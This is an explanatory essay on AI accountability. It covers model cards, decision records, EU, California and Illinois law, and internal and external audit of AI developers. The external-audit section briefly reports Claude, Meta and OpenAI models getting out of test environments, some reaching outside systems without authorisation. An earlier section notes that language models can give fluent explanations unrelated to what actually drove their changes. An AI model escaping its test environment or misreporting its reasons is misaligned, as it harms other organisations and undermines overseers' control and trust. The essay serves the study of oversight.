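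Studies of model cards mostly use Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Researchers had analysed 32,000 model cards before *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 from the site in more detail. Over 90% of those 100 cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% covered uses the model was not meant for, and about 20% covered how to interpret its workings. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined the whole site and found that 67% of models had a card, with a median length of about 238 words.

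Popular models have longer cards, but these mainly help people run the model. In a sample of 18 cards, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found code in 17 and material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 cards by hand and found only a weak link between how complete they were and how well the models performed.

Erfan and colleagues ran the largest recent test of what the cards contain. They took the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and used a program to extract information from each into a standard form. The results look dismal:

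| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| Training or reference datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0.00% |

The zero for intended use is hard to believe, because researchers who read cards themselves often find material on appropriate uses. The program more likely missed it, and may have missed many meaningful descriptions too. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 results, but only against the program's own score reports, which would not reveal this kind of error. Comparisons between groups of models are safer, because the program probably makes similar mistakes in each. Models that linked to both a research paper and a dataset listed limitations 49% of the time, compared with 7% for models that linked to neither.

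The gap between "any description" and "meaningful description" is still a useful warning for anyone who checks decision records by counting completed fields. A bank could score 100% on such a check by entering "business need" as the reason for every release.

### When AI agents make the choices

Decision records presuppose that somebody made a decision, and AI agents are making this less clear. According to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the amount of code per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 level. At Google DeepMind, AI also wrote most production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude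 had also led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

When a colleague's code output grows 45-fold, an engineer who could once read all of it can read only about 2% at the same speed. A human signature on each change therefore means less than it did. Design choices are also easier to miss. Suppose the bank asks an agent to tidy up the fraud model's test data, and the agent drops every payment with no recorded age. If many of those customers are old, the measured age gap may shrink even though the model has not changed. The version history shows the deleted rows, but the reason for deleting them may be deep in a long transcript or not recorded at all.

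Asking the agent afterwards why it made a change is not enough, because language models can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with what led to the change. An auditor should treat that explanation as a claim to test. A better record would include the instruction, the agent's version and permissions, the transcript, the tests it ran, and the name of the person who accepted the work, with a note of what they looked at. The bank could let agents make routine changes freely but require a human decision, with a full record, whenever a change affects the model's purpose, data, metric, threshold or release. The agent should not be able to edit its own logs.

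Agents also make it easier to produce false records. A company that once had to invent six months of reasons by hand can now generate them in an afternoon, including rejected options and believable disagreements. Auditors will then catch fewer backdated records by looking for uniform wording and missing dissent, and will have to rely more on outside timestamps.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. A model used to decide who gets a loan would be high-risk, but the bank's fraud model probably would not, because the act exempts fraud detection from the credit-scoring category.

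These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amending law signed on 8 July 2026 (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. For those products, the Commission may also limit some of the duties where those safety laws give equal or better protection (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models have had separate documentation duties since August 2025.

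According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation before they put a system on the market and keep it up to date, with a simpler option for smaller firms. Annex IV, also published by the Commission, comes close to requiring decision records, because the documentation must include the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs made to comply with the act. But a provider could write the rationale in the week before launch, long after making the choice, and Annex IV does not require a record of dissent.

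The systems must also be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page says the logs should help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must record at least the times of use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

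Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*. They must keep logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer, according to the institute's copy of Article 19. Someone investigating a three-year-old complaint could therefore find the provider's reasons but no log of what the system did.

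California's law already applies, but it covers far fewer companies. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in 2025 and regulates developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. They may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

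*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 does not require companies to record each decision as they make it, and its 30-day limit gives them enough time to write a justification with some hindsight. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal. It argues that oversight starts too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

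## Internal audit: examining the work from inside

A decision record does little for accountability until somebody other than its author checks it. Inside an organisation, internal auditors do this. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". AI researchers often use the term for any audit by an organisation's own people, such as Playtech's check for gender bias. In corporate governance, it means a permanent function that evaluates how well a company manages its risks, is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors. A company that carries out good bias audits may still have nobody responsible for telling the board how good they are.

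### The three lines model

Most listed companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could apply it. In the bank's case, the first line is the fraud team, which builds and runs the model and is responsible for the risk that it blocks the wrong payments. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who write policies, give the fraud team specialist help and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee.

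The board needs its own source of information because most of its members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. If the chief risk officer reports that the fraud model's age gap is 0.3 points, the head of internal audit can tell the board how far to trust that figure. The auditors may have found, for example, that the fraud team left out payments with no recorded age.

Safety and ethics teams usually belong to the first or second line, though they are easily mistaken for internal audit because they also criticise products. A safety team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is building part of the product, which is first-line work. One that advises on launches and challenges other teams' risk assessments is doing second-line work. Both kinds of team are normally part of management, and the executive they answer to may also want the product released. Schuett adds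 that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and suggests that companies should generally give the second-line role to risk and legal staff. Anthropic has a team with a mandate to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail, which is closer to auditing. It would count as internal audit in the corporate sense only if it were independent of management and reported to the board.

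Critics of the model argue that second-line staff are too close to the people making money and often lack the skills to challenge them. They also warn of a false sense of security, because each line may assume that another has caught the problem. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, researchers found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. However, an audit could reassure managers without reducing the risk itself.

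### Auditing a photo booth

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) sets out the best-known procedure for auditing an AI product from inside. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The framework has five stages. In one hypothetical example, a consultancy is building a smile detector for a company that wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. The consultancy's own auditors check the work against its principles, which include fairness and privacy.

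The auditors begin with **scoping**. The product team gives them a requirements document and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which sets out who could be harmed and how badly. They should barely interact with the system at this stage. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The booth seems almost harmless at this point, since the worst likely outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer.

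During **mapping**, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and interview them. They then produce a map of the people involved, an overview of the system and a report on the interviews. They ask about choices that the metrics don't show, such as whether the team behind a smile-triggered camera worries more about missed smiles or about photos taken too early.

They also start a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method engineers use for aircraft and medical devices. Before anything has gone wrong, they list the ways a design could fail, the effect of each failure, and what would prevent it. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA for ethical risks in AI products on the market. In the booth example, they quickly identify people whom the smile detector might exclude, such as autistic customers who express emotions differently and customers from cultures where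 people don't smile for formal photographs.

The third stage is **artefact collection**. The auditors work through a checklist of the documents that should exist, including the model card and the datasheet for the training data. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. About 78% of the people in it are aged 45 or under, so the detector may work less well for older customers. Raji and colleagues also report that 85.8% of the faces are darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned, but they probably swapped the labels. An auditor should catch this kind of error by looking at the photographs.

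If documents are missing, the auditors may require the product team to write them after the fact, or the auditors may write them. This part of the framework is risky because documents written late are weaker evidence, and auditors who write them would be examining their own work at the next audit.

In the **testing** stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways the FMEA predicts. They record the results and draw up a risk chart that combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity. The entries below are illustrative and based partly on risks that Raji and colleagues mention.

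| Failure | Effect | Likelihood | Severity | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booth misses unusual smiles | Some autistic customers get no photo | High | Medium | Try a wide range of expressions |
| The booth misses older customers' smiles | Older customers get no photo | Medium | Medium | Compare detection rates by age |
| The booth keeps face images without consent | Customers lose control of biometric data | Low | High | Inspect what the booth stores and deletes |
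| The client treats smiles as a sign of happiness | The client draws false conclusions about customers | Low | Medium | Ask what else the client does with the data |

Raji and colleagues estimate likelihood from how often failures occur in adversarial testing, where auditors deliberately choose inputs to break the system. This seems wrong. If an auditor tries 50 odd expressions and the booth misses 20, the auditor has found 20 ways to defeat it but can't conclude that it will miss 40% of customers. To estimate that rate, the auditor would need a sample of people like those who use the booth. The severity ratings are more defensible, since they come from the social impact assessment and the interviews.

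The last stage is **reflection**, in which the auditors update the FMEA with the test results and compare it with the principles from scoping. They and the engineers then write a plan to reduce the remaining risks. For the booth, the plan might be to retrain the detector on more varied faces, switch the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on, and explain on screen how the booth handles images. Raji and colleagues would then let the project go ahead. They also apply the stages to an imagined tool that screens families for child abuse, where a missed case could leave a child dead and a false alarm could separate a family. They conclude that the company might have to cancel the tool.

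After the audit, the auditors gather these documents into a design history file, a practice borrowed from medical device regulation, and condense the file into a summary report. Management and the audit team can review the plan for reducing risks before deciding whether to launch. Someone must still check later that the engineers carried out the plan. Raji and colleagues don't specify how close the detection rates must be, so the company would need a threshold like Playtech's before the auditors could report a clear pass or fail.

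"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" describes the internal audit process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Both of its examples are hypothetical, so the paper offers a usable procedure but no evidence that the procedure prevents harm.

### What happened at AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes a 12-month study of AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with over 76,000 employees, as it prepared for and went through an audit against its own ethics principles. The researchers sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some of them several times. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, which gave the researchers unusual access but also a possible reason to judge the company favourably.

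AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the 14-week audit in late 2021, and a professional services firm carried it out. Its report was for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers, so it was closer to an outsourced internal audit, although Mökander and Floridi call it external. The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI and then examined selected projects in depth, using interviews and documents. They asked developers open questions about how and why they had built a system, because yes-or-no questions would have told them less. They did not test any models or inspect any code or data, and one employee said they didn't see what the process had to do with AI.

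Much of the change happened before the auditors arrived. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up procedures to show they were following those principles. Some staff worried that the company was concentrating too much on the audit itself. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system became fairer or safer, so their study shows that an audit can change what managers pay attention to, but not whether patients benefited.

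The first obstacle was deciding what counted as AI. Internal auditors wanted a broad definition so that they missed no risks, while some statisticians and managers objected that they had used the same techniques for years. AstraZeneca settled this with examples. The rules covered an automated statistical test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a statistical test in ordinary data analysis. However, the company had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business areas to help choose projects to examine closely, and a manager could presumably have avoided mentioning a troubled one.

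AstraZeneca's business areas also disagreed about what counted as a risk. Research staff thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the training data for systems from outside suppliers. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its principles only to the systems it builds itself, teams may hand the riskiest projects to suppliers. AstraZeneca had spent six months writing the principles and another year spreading them, but when the audit took place, staff in parts of the company had still not heard of the document that explained how to apply them.

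The audit took about 2,000 hours, or roughly three and a half people working full time for 14 weeks. In the framework of Raji and colleagues, that time covered scoping, mapping and collecting documents, but no testing.

### Choices for frontier developers

The companies that train the most capable models have more to keep secret and less time for audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares these companies' main options for internal audit.

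| Choice | Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models | Examines dangerous capabilities and safeguards directly | Needs scarce experts, dates quickly, can hold up releases |
| | Surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring | Shows whether protections work in live use; IT auditors have many of the skills | Cannot show how dangerous the model is |
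| | Governance, such as release decisions | Cheap, and findings stay valid longest | Can look sound while technical controls fail |
| Staff | In-house | Know the company and keep secrets inside it | Outsiders may not believe them |
| | Mixed | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Harder to coordinate; unclear who owns a finding |
| | Outsourced | Quick to set up, with experienced auditors | Must see secrets, know the company less well, may also sell it other services |
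| Frequency | Yearly | Predictable and affordable | Findings may expire before the next audit |
| | Quarterly or half-yearly | Catches problems sooner | Takes a lot of safety and engineering staff's time |
| | When something happens | Fast and focused | Gives less assurance and disrupts other work |
| | Continuous and automated | Finds problems almost as they arise | Costly to build, and somebody must audit the tools |

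The 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax shows the risk of auditing governance alone. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had not patched. An auditor who read only the policies might have been satisfied. Auditing models alone is also not enough, because a model that passes every test can still be stolen if security is poor. A developer therefore needs all three kinds of audit, although it can stagger them.

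Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists. This seems sensible, mainly because few people know both auditing and frontier AI. A company can start with a different arrangement. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later moved to a mixed team, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, or about three a year, so an auditor who examines one release each year will miss most of them. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. Yearly audits make sense for governance, which changes slowly, but the company could instead audit models when specific events occur, such as a model crossing a danger threshold in its tests.

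Auditors also need information, which Gomez and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, policies and board minutes, which show what the company intends.
- **Procedural:** instructions and system documentation, which show how staff should carry out those intentions.
- **Operational:** interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, which show what staff do in practice.
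- **Technical:** logs, code, test results and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

More revealing information could do more damage if it leaked. Stolen model weights give an attacker the model itself, which is far more harmful than a leaked organisation chart. But an auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge whether a control would work if people followed it, not whether they do follow it. Companies can grant narrow access instead of refusing it. OpenAI, for example, gave the outside evaluator Apollo Research time-limited access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If even narrow access is impossible, auditors should state that their conclusion gives only limited assurance.

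### Who hears the bad news

Gomez and colleagues assume that internal auditors report to the board and do not compare this with other reporting lines. Reporting to the chief executive or another senior manager instead would probably get small problems fixed faster, but that manager could then decide whether the board learned of a serious one. Reporting to the board also fits the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under its commitment 8, signatories must assign responsibility for checking that their management of systemic risks is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets companies choose who does the checking.

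The value of an internal auditor's reporting line to the board depends on how much power the board has. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 because they felt he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). At Anthropic, an independent trust can appoint most of the directors, but the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An internal auditor there could report to a well-informed, independent board that does not have the final say.

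There is little public information on whether leading developers have an internal audit function. In the October 2024 version of his paper, Schuett wrote that none of the frontier developers seemed to have one, though companies might not publicise it or might use another name. By contrast, the large technology groups Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had internal audit functions in 2022, but Schuett thought that such teams often neglected AI's risks to society. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

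These observations may already be out of date, especially for Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so finding it at Anthropic would be unsurprising. But internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance, and an auditor can check revenue figures without ever looking at a safety test. Investors and regulators would learn more by asking for the list of audits the board approved for the year.

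### What insiders can and cannot vouch for

Internal auditors can look at the training data, earlier versions and failed tests, while outside auditors often have to study a finished model by sending it questions. Internal auditors can also do this work before release, when changing or abandoning a product is still fairly easy, and they can examine models that the company uses internally and has never released. Because they are there all year, they can notice when staff stop following a procedure a month after an audit. An engineer with a worry can come to them without sending sensitive information outside the company.

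However, internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share its interests, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies sometimes describe their internal audit teams as "independent", although they are independent only of product teams.

Outsiders should therefore trust internal auditors more when they report problems than when they report none. The bank's auditors have little reason to tell the board falsely that the fraud team skipped a test. But if they announce that the model treats older customers fairly, the public cannot tell whether they looked hard or whether management talked them out of a finding. Internal auditors are also poorly placed to judge the board, which approves their plans and receives their reports. Their position inside a company also doesn't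 let them see inside its suppliers, as AstraZeneca's experience shows.

### Signs of failure

Even a well-designed internal audit function can deteriorate. Schuett describes maintaining its independence from senior management as a constant struggle, because managers find informal ways to influence it. A board can look for several signs of deterioration without technical knowledge.

Internal audit can fail when auditors close findings without evidence. Suppose a bank's auditors find that staff are not phoning customers over 80 within an hour of blocking a payment, as the bank committed to do in the release record. If the fraud team replies that it has "updated the process" and the auditors close the finding, nobody knows whether staff are now making the calls. Before closing it, the auditors should check the call logs for a sample of recent blocks. A director can test for this problem by picking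 five closed findings and asking what evidence the auditors saw.

Another warning sign is that no finding ever delays a release. Internal auditors should not approve releases, since they would then share responsibility for a decision they have to audit. But they need the right to take a serious finding to the board, and the release should wait until the board has answered. This will sometimes be expensive. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could plausibly have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the risk assessments. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release "survives a missed revenue target". If auditors have reported serious problems for three years and every product has still launched on its planned date, that authority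 probably doesn't exist in practice.

Auditors may also have to review their own advice. This is a particular danger in AI, where a company may recruit its auditors from the safety team that designed the controls. The joint plan at the end of Raji and colleagues' framework creates the same problem, because an auditor who helped choose the remedy will find it awkward to report a year later that it failed. Banking supervisors recommend a cooling-off period before staff audit work they were recently involved in. If a small company has nobody else with the right knowledge, it should pay an outsider to examine the controls its auditors worked on.

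## Commissioning an external audit: scope, independence and access

Outsiders have little reason to believe internal auditors who report no problems, so a company that wants the public's trust has to commission an external audit. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and negotiates a contract that limits what the auditor may examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers of the most capable models grant access through one-off contracts, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Much of an audit's value therefore depends on choices that the company and the auditor make before the audit begins.

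### What the contract has to settle

Suppose the bank wants to tell customers that an outside auditor has checked its fraud model. It has to start with a claim as specific as its criterion, such as that the model stayed within the half-point limit from January to March 2027. The bank should plan to publish that same claim. If the marketing department wants to say something broader, the bank must either expand the audit to cover it or limit the advertisement to what was audited.

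Next, the bank and the auditor need criteria. The bank already has its half-point limit, but an auditor who uses nothing else judges the bank only by a standard it set for itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. The paper would let auditors define some of the metrics themselves. Companies may object that they could then fail a test they hadn't been told about. A fair compromise would be to fix all the criteria before the auditor sees any results, let the auditor propose some of them, and keep only the individual test cases secret.

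The contract must also specify whether the audit covers a model, the product built around it, or the whole organisation. For a frontier developer, an audit of released products alone would miss the test environments where incidents have already occurred. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from testing environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. A whole-organisation audit would cover those environments, but it costs more and can be superficial, as when AstraZeneca's auditors spent about 2,000 hours without testing a model.

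The auditor's access should depend on the claim being checked. To check the bank's figures, the auditor needs the payment log itself and an explanation of how staff decide which payments were genuine. For frontier developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* lists model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with access in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to give. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The paper also suggests using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This is riskier, because an auditor who reads only a summary cannot see what it leaves out, and the company might control the system that wrote it. The report should list every refusal of access.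 If the bank withholds the log, the auditor should report "we could not determine this", not "no findings".

The contract should set a fee and payment dates that do not depend on the audit's conclusion. It should also require both sides to disclose any other business between them, because an auditor who earns ten times as much from advising the bank as from auditing it has a lot to lose by annoying it.

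The parties should agree before the audit on a publication date and on who may redact what, because vague terms are hard to fix later. If the bank can decide whether to release a report after reading it, it can commission three audits and publish only the most favorable. The auditor also needs the right to correct the bank publicly if the bank misdescribes the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* allows the public version to be a summary or redacted, but recommends that the full report go to the board, executives and sometimes regulators.

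Finally, the two sides need to settle how they will handle disagreements. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers a case in which an evaluator finds a serious security weakness in a frontier model and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow its scope. Desai, whose company sells AI assurance, says the evaluator must be able to stand behind the evidence. A contract can make this easier, for example by giving the developer ten working days to point out factual errors in a draft, after which the auditor decides what to change and prints any remaining objections beside the finding. An arbitrator could rule on whether a passage reveals a trade secret, but not on whether the finding is true. If the developer dismisses the auditor, or the auditor resigns, the auditor should be free to tell the board and any regulator why.

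### A true report that misleads

The choice of what to audit can do more damage than a false statement. Suppose an auditor agrees to examine only a bank's fraud model and samples 200,000 genuine payments, 40,000 of them by customers over 65. The model blocked 440 of the older customers' payments (1.1%) and 1,280 of the other 160,000 (0.8%). The gap of 0.3 percentage points is within the limit, so the auditor truthfully reports that the model met its criterion.

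However, the bank checks for fraud with fixed rules as well as the model. One rule blocks any large online payment from a customer who has not shopped online for a year. The rules together blocked another 400 genuine payments by customers over 65 and 320 by other customers.

| What the auditor examines | Blocked, over 65 | Blocked, everyone else | Gap | Within 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.3 points | Yes |
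| The model and the rules | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 points | No |

A customer whose card is declined does not care which piece of software declined it. If an independent auditor examines only a bank's fraud model and finds no problem, the bank can truthfully say so. Most readers will then conclude that older customers have nothing to complain about, even though other software may be unfairly declining their cards.

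The bank may not have planned this. The model is the obvious thing to audit because it has an owner, a model card and a documented threshold, whereas the rules might have accumulated in a spreadsheet over fifteen years. An organisation-level audit would also examine who can add a rule and whether anyone tests it first.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. A better scope would start from the event that matters to the customer, a blocked payment, and include everything that can cause it. When that is too expensive, the report's opening paragraph and any summary the bank publishes should name the parts that the auditor left out. Desai similarly advises executives choosing an AI vendor to find out which safeguards the assessor examined and what the assessor excluded.

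### How much the auditor takes on trust

Even with the right scope, an audit report may depend heavily on what the company told the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and many co-authors published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much a report relies on the company's word. Some co-authors work for organisations, including Apollo Research and UL Solutions, that assess AI and would probably get more work if companies adopted the scheme. That is a reason to look closely at the recommendations, but the levels are useful to anyone who reads an audit report.

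| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusion covers | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements | Also risks that arise from the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
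| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible; research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The same range | Not yet feasible; research and later pilots |

Suppose a developer says that the model it gave the auditor for testing is the one its customers use. An auditor at AAL-1 might accept this and state the assumption in the report. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the developer's release records with the test version and question the engineers who deployed it. Either check would catch an honest mix-up, but both might miss a developer that had prepared false records and told its engineers what to say. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that possibility too.

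According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Much of the difficulty is probably that the auditor has to prove a negative, for instance that there is no second model, deleted log or unreported training run. The company owns the computers that produce nearly all the evidence. Outside timestamps can show that a record has not changed, but not that the company handed over every record. An auditor would need an independent way to establish what the company's chips had done, without seeing secrets that could help a thief or a rival. The auditor would also need a company willing to accept this scrutiny and enough specialists to carry it out.

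The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice in AI, so many existing assessments presumably fall below even the recommended starting point. An auditor working at AAL-1 or AAL-2 assumes at least some honesty on the developer's part, so a clean report does not show that the developer was honest. This assumption is reasonable when a lie would be hard to keep up and damaging if exposed, but it is much less safe when a single finding could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

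### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois has turned some of these contract terms into legal duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The details below follow the engrossed bill, which predates final passage, so the enacted wording may differ.

The audit duty covers "large frontier developers", which the act defines by the same thresholds as California's SB 53: more than 10²⁶ computing operations and annual revenue above $500 million. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The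 incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The bank's fraud model is far outside the act's scope.

The act bans the developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as an auditor owning shares in the developer or earning a bonus for a clean report. They are less clear about consulting, because the act does not define "financial interest". A developer could argue that an auditor who also sells it security advice has no financial interest in it.

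The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. This prevents a developer from showing its auditor only what it shows the public. The developer may still impose security rules, such as requiring review on its own premises and limiting note-taking, copying and removal of material. Some of these limits make sense for information that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they also weaken the auditor in a dispute. An auditor without notes or copies has little evidence if the developer later denies what a document said.

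The signed report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out their responsibilities. It must also list the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Readers could use the kind of information reviewed to work out roughly which assurance level the audit reached.

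Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The auditor has no stated right to object to the developer's redactions. State officials who ask for the report are entitled under the act only to a version with permitted redactions. If a developer redacted the most damaging finding as a trade secret, officials might have to go to court to read it.

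A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity may hurt more than the fine.

### Compliance with the company's own rules

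The auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer has complied with one section of the act. That section mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which must describe its approach to ten subjects, such as cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. Within those subjects, the developer chooses nearly everything an auditor would measure, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous.

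Suppose two developers test whether their models can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. One promises to add safeguards if novices using its model complete 20% of the steps, and the other if they complete 80%. Novices complete 50% with either model. The first developer will fail its audit unless it adds safeguards, while the second can pass without doing anything. An auditor assessing internal controls could criticise the 80% threshold, but could hardly call it a violation, because the act sets no number. The bank that sets its own limit at ten points has the same advantage.

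Legislators chose this design because a threshold written into the law in 2026 might have been useless by the first audit in 2028. The act also requires each developer to publish its framework, so critics can compare the 20% and 80% thresholds and ask the second developer to explain its choice. Developers must justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, which makes it harder to loosen a threshold quietly just before breaching it.

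The audited section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could therefore check a developer's public reassurances against its internal test results, which may be the most valuable part of the audit. But the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in separate sections, so an audit limited to what the act requires might not check whether the developer had reported an incident on time.

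### What 10²⁶ operations leaves out

The computing threshold may become a bigger weakness than the self-written criteria, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose a company with enough revenue to be covered trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then uses a better method to train a more capable one with 5 × 10²⁵.

A company with even one model above the computing-power threshold is a large frontier developer and needs an auditor. But its framework has to cover only its "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold. An auditor could spend months on a model that used a lot of computing power and have no duty to examine a more capable one that used less. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would not need an auditor.

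Whether a model falls below the threshold can also depend on which computing power is counted. Illinois counts the original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It does not specify whether to include the computing power another model used to generate the training data.

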